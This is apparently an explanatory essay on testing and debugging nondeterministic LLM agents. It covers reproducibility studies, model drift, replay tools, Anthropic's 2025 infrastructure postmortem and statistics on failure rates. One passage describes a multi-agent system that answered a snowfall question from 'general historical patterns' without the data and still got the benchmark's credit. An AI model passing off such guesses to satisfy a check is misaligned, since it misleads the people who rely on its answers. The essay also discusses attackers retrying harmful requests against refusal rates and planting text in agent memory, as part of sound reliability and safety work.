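Pass rates still require an oracle to judge each answer, and for open-ended tasks there may be no written correct answer to compare against. Property-based testing replaces the expected answer with a rule that every output must satisfy. The tester generates many inputs and checks each output against the rule. For the support agent, one rule is that a refund never exceeds what the customer paid.

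Metamorphic testing checks a relation between the outputs for two or more related inputs. Under the definition in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the relation must be a necessary property of a correct program, so a violation indicates a fault even if the tester doesn't know the right output. The tester transforms a source input into a follow-up input, runs the program on both and checks the relation. In one of the paper's examples, a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative must give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" the same label.

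For the support agent, the source input *x*₁ could be "My lamp arrived broken. I'd like a refund." The follow-up *x*₂ could be "I'd like a refund. My lamp arrived broken." The order of the sentences shouldn't matter, so if *f* is the agent's first action, the relation is

$$f(x_1) = f(x_2)$$

Now suppose the agent looks up the order for *x*₁ but escalates the case for *x*₂. For a deterministic program, this would be a clear violation. But this agent samples its first action, looking up the order with probability 0.665, escalating with 0.245 and asking for detail with 0.090. Even if the sentence order makes no difference whatever, two runs will choose different actions with probability

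$$1 - (0.665^2 + 0.245^2 + 0.090^2) = 0.49$$

The relation would fail on about half of all pairs, just as it would if the tester sent *x*₁ twice. A single violation can therefore mean that the agent is sensitive to word order, or that its answers vary whatever the wording. The tester may also have chosen a bad relation, since a seemingly harmless rewording sometimes changes the meaning.

To separate the first two explanations, the tester can run each message many times and measure how often the agent's action changes between reruns. If the action differs more often between the two wordings than between reruns of the same wording, the wording matters. The relation then becomes a claim that the agent is equally likely to take each action under either wording, and testing it takes many runs because it compares rates. Dobslaw and colleagues make the same distinction in their example of a program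 that sorts bug reports, measuring agreement between reruns of identical text separately from agreement between paraphrases.

The refund rule is different because if the agent refunds $4,000 on a $40 order even once, the team knows it can make that mistake, even if it happened by chance. Dobslaw and colleagues recommend failing a test after any single violation of a safety, security or legal compliance property. Even then, the violation doesn't show that the latest change introduced the fault. If no violation occurs, the team can only put an upper limit on how often one might.

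### Changes that nobody on the team made

All these comparisons assume that the team knows what changed. When the model runs on another company's servers, that company can change it while the team's code stays the same.

Providers offer some protection by letting users pin a model version. A name like "gpt-4o" can refer to different models over time, while "gpt-4o-2024-05-13" refers to one dated version. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) report in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* that OpenAI has promised not to make changes that affect a pinned model's outputs. They wanted to test this promise but couldn't, because too few of the studies they examined had specified a dated version.

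*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* gives some evidence, collected from outside the providers, that model services change over time. The researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities of the first token of each reply and used a statistical test to distinguish lasting shifts from ordinary fluctuation. In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of further training. It found 37 likely changes on 29 of the services, at seven providers. Of the 37 changes, 34 involved open-weight models, whose names might lead customers to expect fixed weights.

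The method doesn't show whether a provider changed the weights, compressed them, or only moved the model to different software or GPUs. Some of the 37 changes may therefore have had no effect users would notice. It also works only where a provider reveals token probabilities, which 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter did. For the rest, customers mostly have to trust the provider or run their own tests regularly.

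A stored pass rate is a poor baseline because the model may have changed since it was recorded. Suppose a support agent passed 95% of its tests in March, and a version with a new prompt passes 90% in June. The new prompt may have caused the drop, or the model may have changed in April. To find out, the team has to run the March version again in June, preferably alternating it with the new one so that both run under the same conditions. If the March version now also passes 90%, the new prompt probably didn't cause the drop. The model can also change during a long test, and *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that such drift can undermine the decision to stop an evaluation early.

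This remedy is no longer available once the provider retires the old model, because the team can't run the March version. The team can then compare the new version only with the March results it already saved. A fair comparison is possible only while both models are available.

### Attempts to reproduce published results

Angermeir and colleagues tested whether they could reproduce published results from commercial models. In October 2025 they reported on 85 papers from two leading software engineering conferences of 2024, 69 of which used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of those 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, and the code ran for only five of the 18. The researchers repeated each of the five experiments up to 30 times, spending at most $500 per study. They counted an original result as reproducible if it fell within the middle 95% of their own results.

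Of the five studies, two were partly reproducible and three were not reproducible. One of the three had reported that language models successfully translated Python programs into other languages 79.9% of the time. Researchers who repeated the experiment 15 times got success rates of 45.6% to 55.3%. For Go programs, the original rate was 85.5%, and the repetitions produced rates of 50.1% to 54.5%.

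Random variation can't explain gaps of that size, since the repetitions differed by about 10 points at most. The original paper didn't specify a dated version of GPT-4, so the researchers had to choose one. They also had to rebuild the environment in which the translated programs ran. The gaps could come from the model version, the environment, or something else.

One of the partly reproducible studies, which used GPT-3.5 to find security flaws in code, was hard to reproduce because its results varied so much between runs. Over 30 runs of the same setup, precision (the share of reported flaws that were real) ranged from 50% to 82%. The original figure of 75.2% fell within that range, but so would almost any plausible figure. Accuracy varied by only about 4 points, so the number of runs a team needs also depends on what it measures.

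Most of the obstacles had nothing to do with language models. Of the 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data, and another 15 provided too little to use. Eight didn't name the model. The only obstacle specific to commercial models was their retirement, which affected at least four of the 18 studies that had looked usable. These were research projects, but a company that fails to record its model version and settings will have the same trouble.

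### What developers do in practice

In *Testing the Untestable?* (August 2025), Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues analyzed 99 reports by students in a third-year university course to study how people test software built around a language model. The students had worked in 21 teams to build and deploy such software, including meal planners and recommendation services. They had learned standard testing techniques, and their testing counted toward their grades.

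The students mostly tested manually, typically by trying various prompts and judging the answers themselves. Fewer teams wrote automated tests. One student wrote that unit tests "were not effective for LLM features" because the same input could give different outputs. Another said that unpredictability made automated testing "a bit unreliable". Teams that automated tests often checked an answer's format but not its content, and some had their products retry or fall back on another response when the format was wrong.

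One student described how their team "altered our query many times until we received consistent and correct results". This has the same flaw as stopping a significance test at the first good result. If a team tries 20 prompts that each succeed 70% of the time and keeps the first one to succeed five times in a row, it will almost certainly find one, but that prompt will still fail 30% of the time.

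The participants were students, so the study doesn't show how experienced engineers work, but professional projects can leave similar gaps. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examined Qwen Code CLI, a public coding agent, and found substantial drops in quality in released versions. The project's automated tests checked that its functions worked, but none measured how many tasks the agent completed. Some of the drops were associated with changes to the code that connects the agent to its model and manages the text the model receives. That code could pass all its tests even when the agent's performance had fallen.

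Developers can still write exact tests for such code by replacing the model with a test double. *Chronicle* (2026), for example, turns a recorded incident into a regression test by running the new code against saved model outputs.

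## Why a failure may not come back when it is investigated

Before a developer can turn an incident into a regression test, somebody has to find out what went wrong. With ordinary software, a developer reproduces the failure, isolates its cause, repairs the code, and reruns the case. For the nurse's 3,000-milligram report, the developer could isolate the cause by deleting one of the child's two earlier doses from the record. If the program then gives the right answer, the fault probably lies in how it adds up several doses, because nothing else changed.

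Suppose the support agent has refunded an order that didn't qualify. The developer restores the order to its earlier state and sends the customer's message again, and this time the agent correctly declines. This makes it harder to find the cause and to test a repair. If the developer deletes a sentence from the message and the agent declines again, the sentence may still be irrelevant, because the agent also declined with it in place. For the same reason, a correct answer after a repair doesn't show that the repair worked.

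### How many runs it takes to see a failure again

If a failure has probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, that number must be no higher than 0.05, which gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

rounded up to a whole number. When *p* is small, this is roughly 3 divided by *p*.

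| Failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 65% |
| 2% | 149 | 18% |
| 1% | 299 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1% |

A developer who tries ten times and closes the report as "could not reproduce" has learned very little about a failure that occurs in 0.1% of conversations, because ten clean runs were almost certain whether or not the report was true. With 10,000 conversations a day, about ten of the shop's customers will still run into that failure every day.

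The formula also works only if the failure is as likely on the developer's machine as it was for the customer. If the failure only happens when the server is busy, its rate on an idle test server may be zero, in which case no number of runs there will reproduce it.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how often failures return. They gave 200 web tasks to three multi-agent systems, in which several agents share the work, and collected 536 failed runs out of 600. They then repeated each failed run three times from the beginning, with the model at temperature 0. The same failure came back in 68% of the reruns, and 41% of the failures came back in all three. If every failure had the same 68% chance of returning, only 31% would have come back all three times, so some failures must be much more repeatable than others.

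The 68% figure looks better than it is because these systems failed almost nine tasks in ten. In a product that mostly works, a typical failure would presumably return much less often. Successes were no more stable than failures. When the researchers reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 reruns failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once.

### When a repair seems to work

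Suppose the agent issued a bad refund once in a hundred runs, and the developer has changed its instructions. Twenty reruns produce no bad refunds. Without any repair, the chance of the same result would have been

$$0.99^{20} = 0.818$$

so the clean runs are hardly evidence for the repair. A developer who thought beforehand that the change had an even chance of removing the failure should now put that chance at about 55%. After 299 clean runs it would be about 95%.

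Even 299 runs may not be enough. If the repair only halved the failure rate, to 0.5%, there would still be a 22% chance of seeing no failures in 299 runs. The original rate is also uncertain if it comes from a single failure in 100 runs, which is compatible with true rates from about 0.03% to 5.4%. At a true rate of 0.1%, an unrepaired agent would complete 299 runs without a failure 74% of the time.

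The same problem affects research on automatic repair, where a system often gets several attempts and a failure counts as repaired if one of them succeeds. Luan and colleagues tried three such methods on their 536 failures, with up to three attempts each. Having the system reflect on its failed answer before trying again succeeded on 4.3% of the tasks, and having a separate agent criticize the answer succeeded on 3.7%. Restarting the task without any information about the failure did best, at 6.9%. At least in these systems, feedback gave no visible advantage over trying again without it.

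Some repair attempts succeeded without fixing the cause of the failure. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. In the original run and every repair attempt, the web pages the agents extracted lacked the observations they needed. With both feedback methods, the agents answered that the rate could not be determined. After a plain restart, they answered 30%, acknowledging that they had relied on general historical patterns, and the benchmark accepted that answer.

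### What an exact rerun needs

A developer who could repeat the failed run exactly would not need hundreds of attempts, but an exact repeat requires a record of everything that affected the run. The last column of this table applies to a customer, such as the shop, who uses a commercial model through the provider's servers.

| What the record must hold | What this includes | Can the customer record it? |
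|---|---|---|
| Full context | Instructions, conversation, retrieved documents, stored memory, list of tools | Yes, except anything the provider adds |
| Model version | The exact weights | Only a name, sometimes with a date |
| Sampling settings and seed | Temperature, cutoffs, state of the random-number generator | Settings in part, a dependable seed usually not |
| Tool results | Every database row, web page and error message the agent received | Yes, if it saves them at the time |
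| The customer's software | Agent code, rules for retries, libraries | Yes |
| The provider's software and hardware | Kernels, server software, type and number of chips | No |
| Batch and cache | Other requests processed at the same time, work reused from earlier ones | No |

The shop therefore cannot guarantee an exact rerun, however carefully it keeps its logs. But if the logs contain the model's output and the order record it had received, an investigator can still establish that the agent misread the record and then issued the refund. Hydari and Iqbal recommend also logging retries, guardrail decisions, and each change to the agent's state, because the final answer alone often doesn't show where a run went wrong.

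An outside investigator, such as a regulator, depends on the shop for its logs and on the provider for the rest of the evidence. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that public incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which usually omit sensitive material such as the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting). They want developers and the companies that deploy agents to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about tools, and to give investigators access on request.

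European law requires only some of the records an investigator may need. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires logging throughout a high-risk system's life and retention of the logs for at least six months. The Act doesn't specify that the logs must include tool calls or what the agent writes to its memory. Amendments have also postponed its requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Six months may be too short for investigating some attacks, since an attacker can plant text in an agent's memory gradually, long before anyone notices the damage. But a complete record contains customers' private messages, and the longer a company keeps it, the more there is to leak. Pustozerova and colleagues don't settle how to balance the need for records against customers' privacy.

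It is also easy to leave something out of a record without noticing. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) studied 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which agents carry out tasks by writing code. They reran the recorded code with the declared settings, without calling a model, and checked the printed output, the changes to the databases, and the results of the benchmark's own tests. Only 42 of the 71 runs matched on all three.

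The cause was a random-number generator inside the simulated world. In 25 of the 29 mismatches, the text of a login token differed because the simulated apps gave each token a random expiry time. In the other four, the output and the verdict matched but the databases didn't, partly because they held different password-reset codes. When Liu and Lu reset the generator before every step, 68 of the 71 runs matched.

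Most of the mismatches did no harm. Of the 25 runs with different tokens, 24 still ended with the right database contents and verdict. But a match can also be misleading. In one run, replays with and without the resets passed all three checks but ended up with different login tokens. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out with the current token and used the first token to write to a playlist. This worked in one replay, but the app refused the request in the other. A developer who tested a repair from that point could have got a different result depending on which replay came first.

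### Supplying the model's answers from a recording

Since an exact rerun is usually impossible, a team can supply the model's recorded outputs instead. *Chronicle* does this at what it calls boundaries, the points where an agent calls the model, calls a tool or decides what to do next. The developer marks these points in the code, and *Chronicle* saves the input and output each time the agent passes one.

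A full replay needs no model calls. Every boundary returns its saved output, and the code in between runs just as it did the first time. In a cut-point replay, the developer chooses some boundaries to run live, with new code, and the rest return their saved outputs.

One of the six incidents in the benchmark is a refund whose amount came from the order's identification number. The replay works like this:

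1. The recording supplies the model's original request to refund that amount.
2. The refund tool runs live. The old version pays the money, and a repaired version with a limit on refunds refuses.
3. The model boundary that follows also runs live, and reacts to the refusal.
4. The test passes if the limit stopped the refund.

If the tool itself is deterministic, the old version always fails this test and the repaired one always passes. The choice of boundary matters because, if the recording also replaced the refund tool, the replay would report a payment whether or not anyone had repaired the code. A baseline of this kind failed the faulty version, the repaired version and a harmlessly edited version in all six incidents. Cut-point tests gave the right verdict on all of them.

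The tool's developers then made 192 small changes to the repaired code, such as reversing a comparison, to see which ones the tests would catch. Cut-point tests caught 51, and the baseline caught none. None of the changes that the cut-point tests missed let the recorded unsafe action through. But no test based on these recordings could catch 110 of the changes, because they altered code that the recorded input never reached or left the decision on that input unchanged. If the recorded refund was $4,000, for example, the test gives the same result whether the limit is $500 or $3,000.

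The experiment shows that the mechanism works, but not how well it would work on a long run of a real agent. A deterministic stand-in replaced the model in all six incidents, so 20 full replays gave identical results, as expected. Each incident had only three steps, and the same people wrote the incidents, the repairs and the tests.

The method also depends on the developer marking every source of variation. An unmarked call runs live without warning. If the new code passes a recorded boundary more or fewer times than the old code did, the replay stops with an error, but it doesn't detect a change in the order of calls alone. The method doesn't yet support tools that run in parallel. Because live tools make real changes, a developer who tests a repair to a file-deletion tool should do so on a copy of the files.

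### What a recording can't show about the model

Replaying a recorded model output reproduces how the surrounding code handled it, but doesn't measure how likely the model is to produce that output. The refund test gives the same result whether the model confuses the order number with the amount once in ten conversations or once in a million.

For the same reason, replay can't test a change to the prompt. The recorded output was the model's answer to the old prompt, and only live runs can show how the model responds to the new one. This gives the shop a practical reason to put a refund limit in the tool's code and not just in the agent's instructions. One replay can confirm that the code blocks the recorded refund, while testing a new instruction takes hundreds of runs. The shop may still need to change the instructions, because the limit won't stop an unjustified refund that falls below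 it, such as one for $30.

A developer can learn about the model by replaying a recorded run up to some point and then letting it continue live, many times. This can make a rare failure much easier to study. Suppose the agent misreads the order record in 2% of conversations and, after misreading it, issues a bad refund half the time. Bad refunds then occur in 1% of conversations, and it takes 299 runs from the start to have a 95% chance of reproducing one. If the developer has a recording of a misreading and continues from there, five runs are enough for a 97% chance of another bad refund. Testing a repair to the refund decision takes equally few runs. But those five runs don't measure how often the agent misreads the record.

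Luan and colleagues tested this approach on their 536 failures. Replaying each run up to the step that human annotators had marked as the failure raised the share of reruns with the same failure from 68% to 81%. The gain was about 10 percentage points when the replay covered two or three steps, and about 26 points when it covered nine or more. What happened after the replayed part could still vary. In one case, Wikipedia's servers had answered the original request but rejected the repeated one with a "too many requests" error.

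Continuing a run from different points can also help isolate the decision that caused a failure. That decision may come long before the damage is visible, and coding agents often take more than 40 steps on a single issue, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) proposes returning to each step in turn, letting the model choose again, and measuring how often the run still fails.

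But choosing again at an early step also changes everything that follows. Even an irrelevant first step will appear to matter, because repeating it gives the agent a new chance at the decision that caused the failure. Shah therefore blames the last step at which a new choice still makes a statistically clear difference, since after that the agent is committed to the outcome. The method found the right step in a simulated run with a known cause, but Shah has tried it only with simulated tools, and it assumes that a single step is to blame. For failures with several causes, Shah uses a different calculation that divides the blame among the steps. In a simulation where two steps had to go wrong together, it correctly gave them almost equal shares.

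Repairing a run at a particular step looks more promising than starting over. Luan and colleagues used a monitor to detect suspicious behavior, such as ignoring an error message, then replayed the run up to that point and added a specific instruction. With one attempt each, 20% of the failed tasks then succeeded. Intervening at a random step, without the monitor's diagnosis, succeeded on only 3.7%, so most of the gain can't be due to a rerun succeeding by chance.

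### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. The company eventually found three separate faults in its servers and described them in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

The fault that affected the most people was in the routing of requests. From August 5, the system sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version that could read much longer texts. A load-balancing change on August 29 made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. At its peak, the fault affected 0.18% of requests made through Amazon and less than 0.0004% of those made through Google.

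With 0.8% of requests going to a wrong server, an engineer would need to send 373 independent requests for a 95% chance of reaching one. But the requests weren't independent, because the routing was "sticky". A user whose first message went to a wrong server would probably have the next ones go there too. One person could get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague with the same prompt saw nothing unusual. Either of them would have learned little about other sessions by repeating the prompt in their own.

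On August 25, a configuration error on servers that used Google's TPU chips began giving high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters. The error affected Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The third fault was the hardest to diagnose. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens before sampling. An error in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and settings, and the most likely token could be left out. The same prompt might work in one request and fail in the next. The fault also depended on which operations ran before or after the method and on whether debugging tools were on, so turning them on to investigate could make the fault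 disappear.

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes went missing at temperature 0, and they added a workaround. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, but the workaround had been hiding the compiler error.

The company confirmed that the compiler fault had affected Claude Haiku 3.5. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution. This was sensible because failing to reproduce such an erratic fault was weak evidence that Sonnet 4 was unaffected.

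Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final result of a task can be right even if a token along the way was wrong. The three faults also caused different symptoms on different hardware, and the complaints didn't point to a single cause. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) highlighted, the company said its privacy controls had kept engineers from seeing the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults. Detailed reports from users helped the company isolate two of the faults, according to *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's status page.

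Afterward, Anthropic switched to an exact method for finding the most likely tokens and accepted a small loss of speed. It developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working servers from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a check for unexpected characters and promised better tools for investigating users' reports.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who criticized this plan. He was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests and the company's heavy reliance on more evaluations. His point is a good one for the compiler fault, because finding the largest numbers in a list has a right answer that an ordinary test can check. But a test of that function by itself might have passed, because the fault appeared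 or disappeared depending on the surrounding operations.

A similar investigation in the spring of 2026 involved an ordinary programming error. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company changed Claude Code on March 26 to discard the model's old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour. The code should have done this once per session but repeated it on every turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The error got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests.

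In principle, anyone using the public version could reliably reproduce the error by leaving a session idle for an hour. But Anthropic's staff were partly using a different version, and two unrelated experiments hid the problem from them. At first, the company also found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, and now wants more of its staff to use exactly the same version as its customers.

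## How much safety a set of clean test runs can show

If a failure occurs in 1% of conversations, a developer needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Before a release, the team doesn't know the failure rate. It has run the support agent many times without a bad refund and wants to know how common bad refunds could still be. To answer this, the team needs an estimate of the failure rate, with a margin that reflects how much testing it has done, rather than just a report that the test passed.

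### From clean runs to a failure rate

If the agent issues a bad refund with probability *p* on each independent run, the chance of *n* clean runs is again (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out every value of *p* that would have given the clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest value that remains is the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

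The approximation works for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table's last column applies the bound to the shop's 10,000 daily conversations.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Bad refunds a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9,500 |
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,390 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 295 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 3 |
| 300,000 | 0.0010% | 0.1 |

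If a deterministic program passes a test once, it will pass every time on that input, but a single pass by the agent only rules out a failure rate above 95%, at 95% confidence.

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a test of this size would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. It isn't the probability that the rate is below the bound, which would also depend on what the team had reason to believe before testing. One failure in 100 runs raises the bound from 2.95% to about 4.7%.

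A clean result can hide a weakness that affects every prompt in a suite. Suppose the suite contains 100 harmful requests, and the model complies with each of them 1% of the time. If the team sends each request once, the chance that all 100 pass is

$$0.99^{100} = 0.366$$

So more than a third of the time, the team can truthfully report that the model refused everything. The model sometimes complies with each of these requests, but a reader of that report might conclude that it always refuses them. The bound guards against this mistake because it shows that 100 clean runs are compatible with any compliance rate up to 2.95%. Sending each request ten times would almost certainly produce at least one compliant response, since the chance of 1,000 clean runs is about 0.00004.

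### Why more runs can't replace more prompts

In that example, every prompt had the same failure rate. Real prompts fail at different rates, so it matters whether the team uses its runs to repeat old prompts or to try new ones.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, gives an example of two equal average scores with different variation behind them. A group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Results varied more from question to question on the table set than on the logic set, but the models were more consistent when they met the same question again.

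Let *p*ᵢ be the failure rate on prompt *i*. The variance between prompts, *B*, measures how much these rates differ across all the messages customers might send. The variance within prompts, *W*, is the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), and it measures how much the result changes when the same prompt runs again. If a team draws *m* prompts at random and runs each of them *k* times, the variance of the average failure rate is

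$$\frac{B}{m} + \frac{W}{mk}$$

Suppose a tenth of all messages lead to a bad refund 20% of the time, and the rest never do. The overall failure rate is 2%. The between-prompt variance is 0.1 × 0.2² − 0.02² = 0.0036, and the within-prompt variance is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.016. The square root of the formula gives the standard error, the typical distance between the team's estimate and the true rate:

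| Prompts | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.0099 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.0051 |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 0.0043 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.0031 |

Running each prompt ten times roughly halves the error, but increasing that to 100 times hardly reduces it further. With 200 prompts, the error cannot fall below 0.0042, because *k* appears only in the second term. Even a million repeats would only give the team the exact failure rates for those 200 prompts. Running 2,000 different prompts once each is more informative than running the same 200 prompts 100 times each.

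Counting repeated runs of the same prompts as independent tests is most misleading when every run is clean. Suppose 1% of customers mention a gift card, and the agent always mishandles those messages. A random sample of 200 messages has a 13% chance of containing no gift card. The team could run such a sample 100 times, record 20,000 clean runs and calculate an upper bound of 0.015% on the failure rate, when the true rate is 1%. Because the repeated runs are not independent draws from what customers send, the safe value of *n* is the number of prompts, 200, which gives a bound of 1.5%.

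Running the same prompt repeatedly is still useful for finding which prompts are risky. In the earlier example, about 20 of the 200 prompts can produce a bad refund. Running each prompt once would reveal about four of them, and running each ten times would reveal about 18. Repeats are also the right choice when a particular request matters in itself, such as one for instructions to make a nerve agent.

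NIST says a single score can mean either benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a test's fixed set of questions, or generalized accuracy, which is performance on the larger population of similar questions. Only the *W* term adds uncertainty to benchmark accuracy. Two models may therefore differ significantly on a benchmark even when the evidence can't show that either is better on that kind of question in general. NIST also recommends a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each language model. In NIST's data from 22 language models, these statistical models gave narrower error margins, but they require more assumptions.

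No formula of this kind accounts for the difference between the prompts a team tests and the messages customers send. A team that writes its own 200 prompts tests only what its staff can imagine. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) described the same problem for conventional programs in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warning that test cases must be statistically representative of real use and that a program's reliability can vary considerably from one user to another.

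### Small rates and many uses

If a model has a failure rate of one in 100,000, a team that runs 1,000 tests has a 99% chance of seeing no failures. Over 100 million uses, the same rate produces about 1,000 failures. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does. It would be a nuisance if the model sent 1,000 customers a badly worded apology, but a disaster if it gave 1,000 people a working recipe for a poison.

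Scale also helps anyone who is trying to cause a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model complies with a dangerous request 1% of the time, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and can automate the attempts. A 99% refusal rate therefore gives little protection unless something else limits the number of attempts, such as a monitor that closes the account.

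### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers who test code-writing models often report pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. The opposite measure, pass^*k*, is the chance that all *k* are correct. For a single task with success rate *s*, they are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-s)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = s^k$$

At a success rate of 90%, ten attempts will almost certainly include a correct one, but all ten will be correct only 35% of the time. Devstral 2's results on software repairs also showed a wide gap between how often at least one attempt succeeded and how often all of them did.

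The right measure depends on the purpose. Pass@*k* suits a programmer whose unit tests can pick out a correct attempt. The shop needs pass^*k* because it can't take back a refund. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help somebody make a weapon should use pass@*k*, because a person seeking that help needs only one good answer from *k* attempts.

The measures can also distinguish between agents with the same average success rate. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of their tasks on average. Agent A always succeeds on seven tasks in ten and always fails on the other three. Agent B has a 70% chance of succeeding on every task.

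| | Average | At least once in five | All five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Agent B | 70% | 99.8% | 16.8% |

Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson, in *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, built a benchmark that measures both whether a model can answer a question correctly and whether it does so consistently. They wrote 60 programming problems as templates with blanks for numbers or strings. One template is for a function that adds up the even numbers between two positions in a list, with the positions left blank. They generated 100 questions from each template and had 22 models answer every question five times at each of two temperature settings, for 1,320,000 answers in all. A question counts toward the correctness-potential score if at least one of the five answers is right, and toward the consistent-correctness score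 only if all five are.

Because the questions from one template differ only in their details, a model that has learned the general method should solve all of them. But for a significant portion of the templates, the models solved only some of the questions. Setting the temperature to zero raised consistent correctness for some models but had little effect on accuracy or correctness potential. One would expect this if a temperature of zero mostly makes a model repeat the same answer, right or wrong.

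Honarvar and colleagues argue that in safety-critical work a model that is occasionally correct carries less risk than one that is consistently wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) stresses an advantage of consistent failure. If an agent fails on a fixed set of tasks, developers can identify and deal with those tasks, but they can't target failures that fall on different tasks each time. The two positions are compatible. On any one task, being right sometimes is better than never being right, but if two agents have the same average success rate, the one whose failures are concentrated on particular tasks is easier to make safe. The shop could have a person handle the three tasks that Agent A always fails, but it can't do this for Agent B because it can't predict which tasks Agent B will fail.

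The Princeton University researchers base their comment on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with five runs of each task. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but an overall measure of reliability, which includes consistency between runs, improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and stronger models have come out since. On a customer-service benchmark, the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund, which the final accuracy score would not have shown.

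### The old limit on proving very high reliability

Engineers were estimating software failure rates long before language models. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explained why a rate makes sense even for a deterministic program. Strictly speaking, such a program is either correct or incorrect. But its inputs arrive in an unpredictable sequence, so a faulty program fails at unpredictable times. If it receives *K* inputs an hour and fails on each with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *t* hours is

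$$1-(1-p)^{Kt}$$

which is the formula for an attacker's repeated attempts with *Kt* in place of *k*. Sampling adds another source of randomness, but a count of failures over representative uses has the same meaning as before.

Targets for systems such as flight controls ranged from one failure in ten million missions to one in a billion, for missions of one to ten hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that even a rate of one failure in a billion hours leaves about a 10% chance of a failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Observing a single failure would take, on average, 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

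Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer starts with no useful prior knowledge, the chance of a further period *t* without failure, after a clean period *t*₀, is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

There is therefore an even chance that the next failure will come within a period as long as the one already tested. An observer must see a billion hours without failure before there is an even chance of a billion more. After 1,000 clean test conversations, the shop has an even chance of a bad refund in the next 1,000, which it will handle in less than two and a half hours.

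Repairing faults as they appear doesn't remove the limit. Testing tends to find the largest faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it helps less. In data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that increasing testing time almost twelvefold made the expected time to the next failure less than four times as long. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so clean runs from before the repair no longer count in full. This problem is more serious for a language model, because the team can't tell which behavior has stayed the same after a change to the prompt or weights.

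### Whether the limit applies to language models

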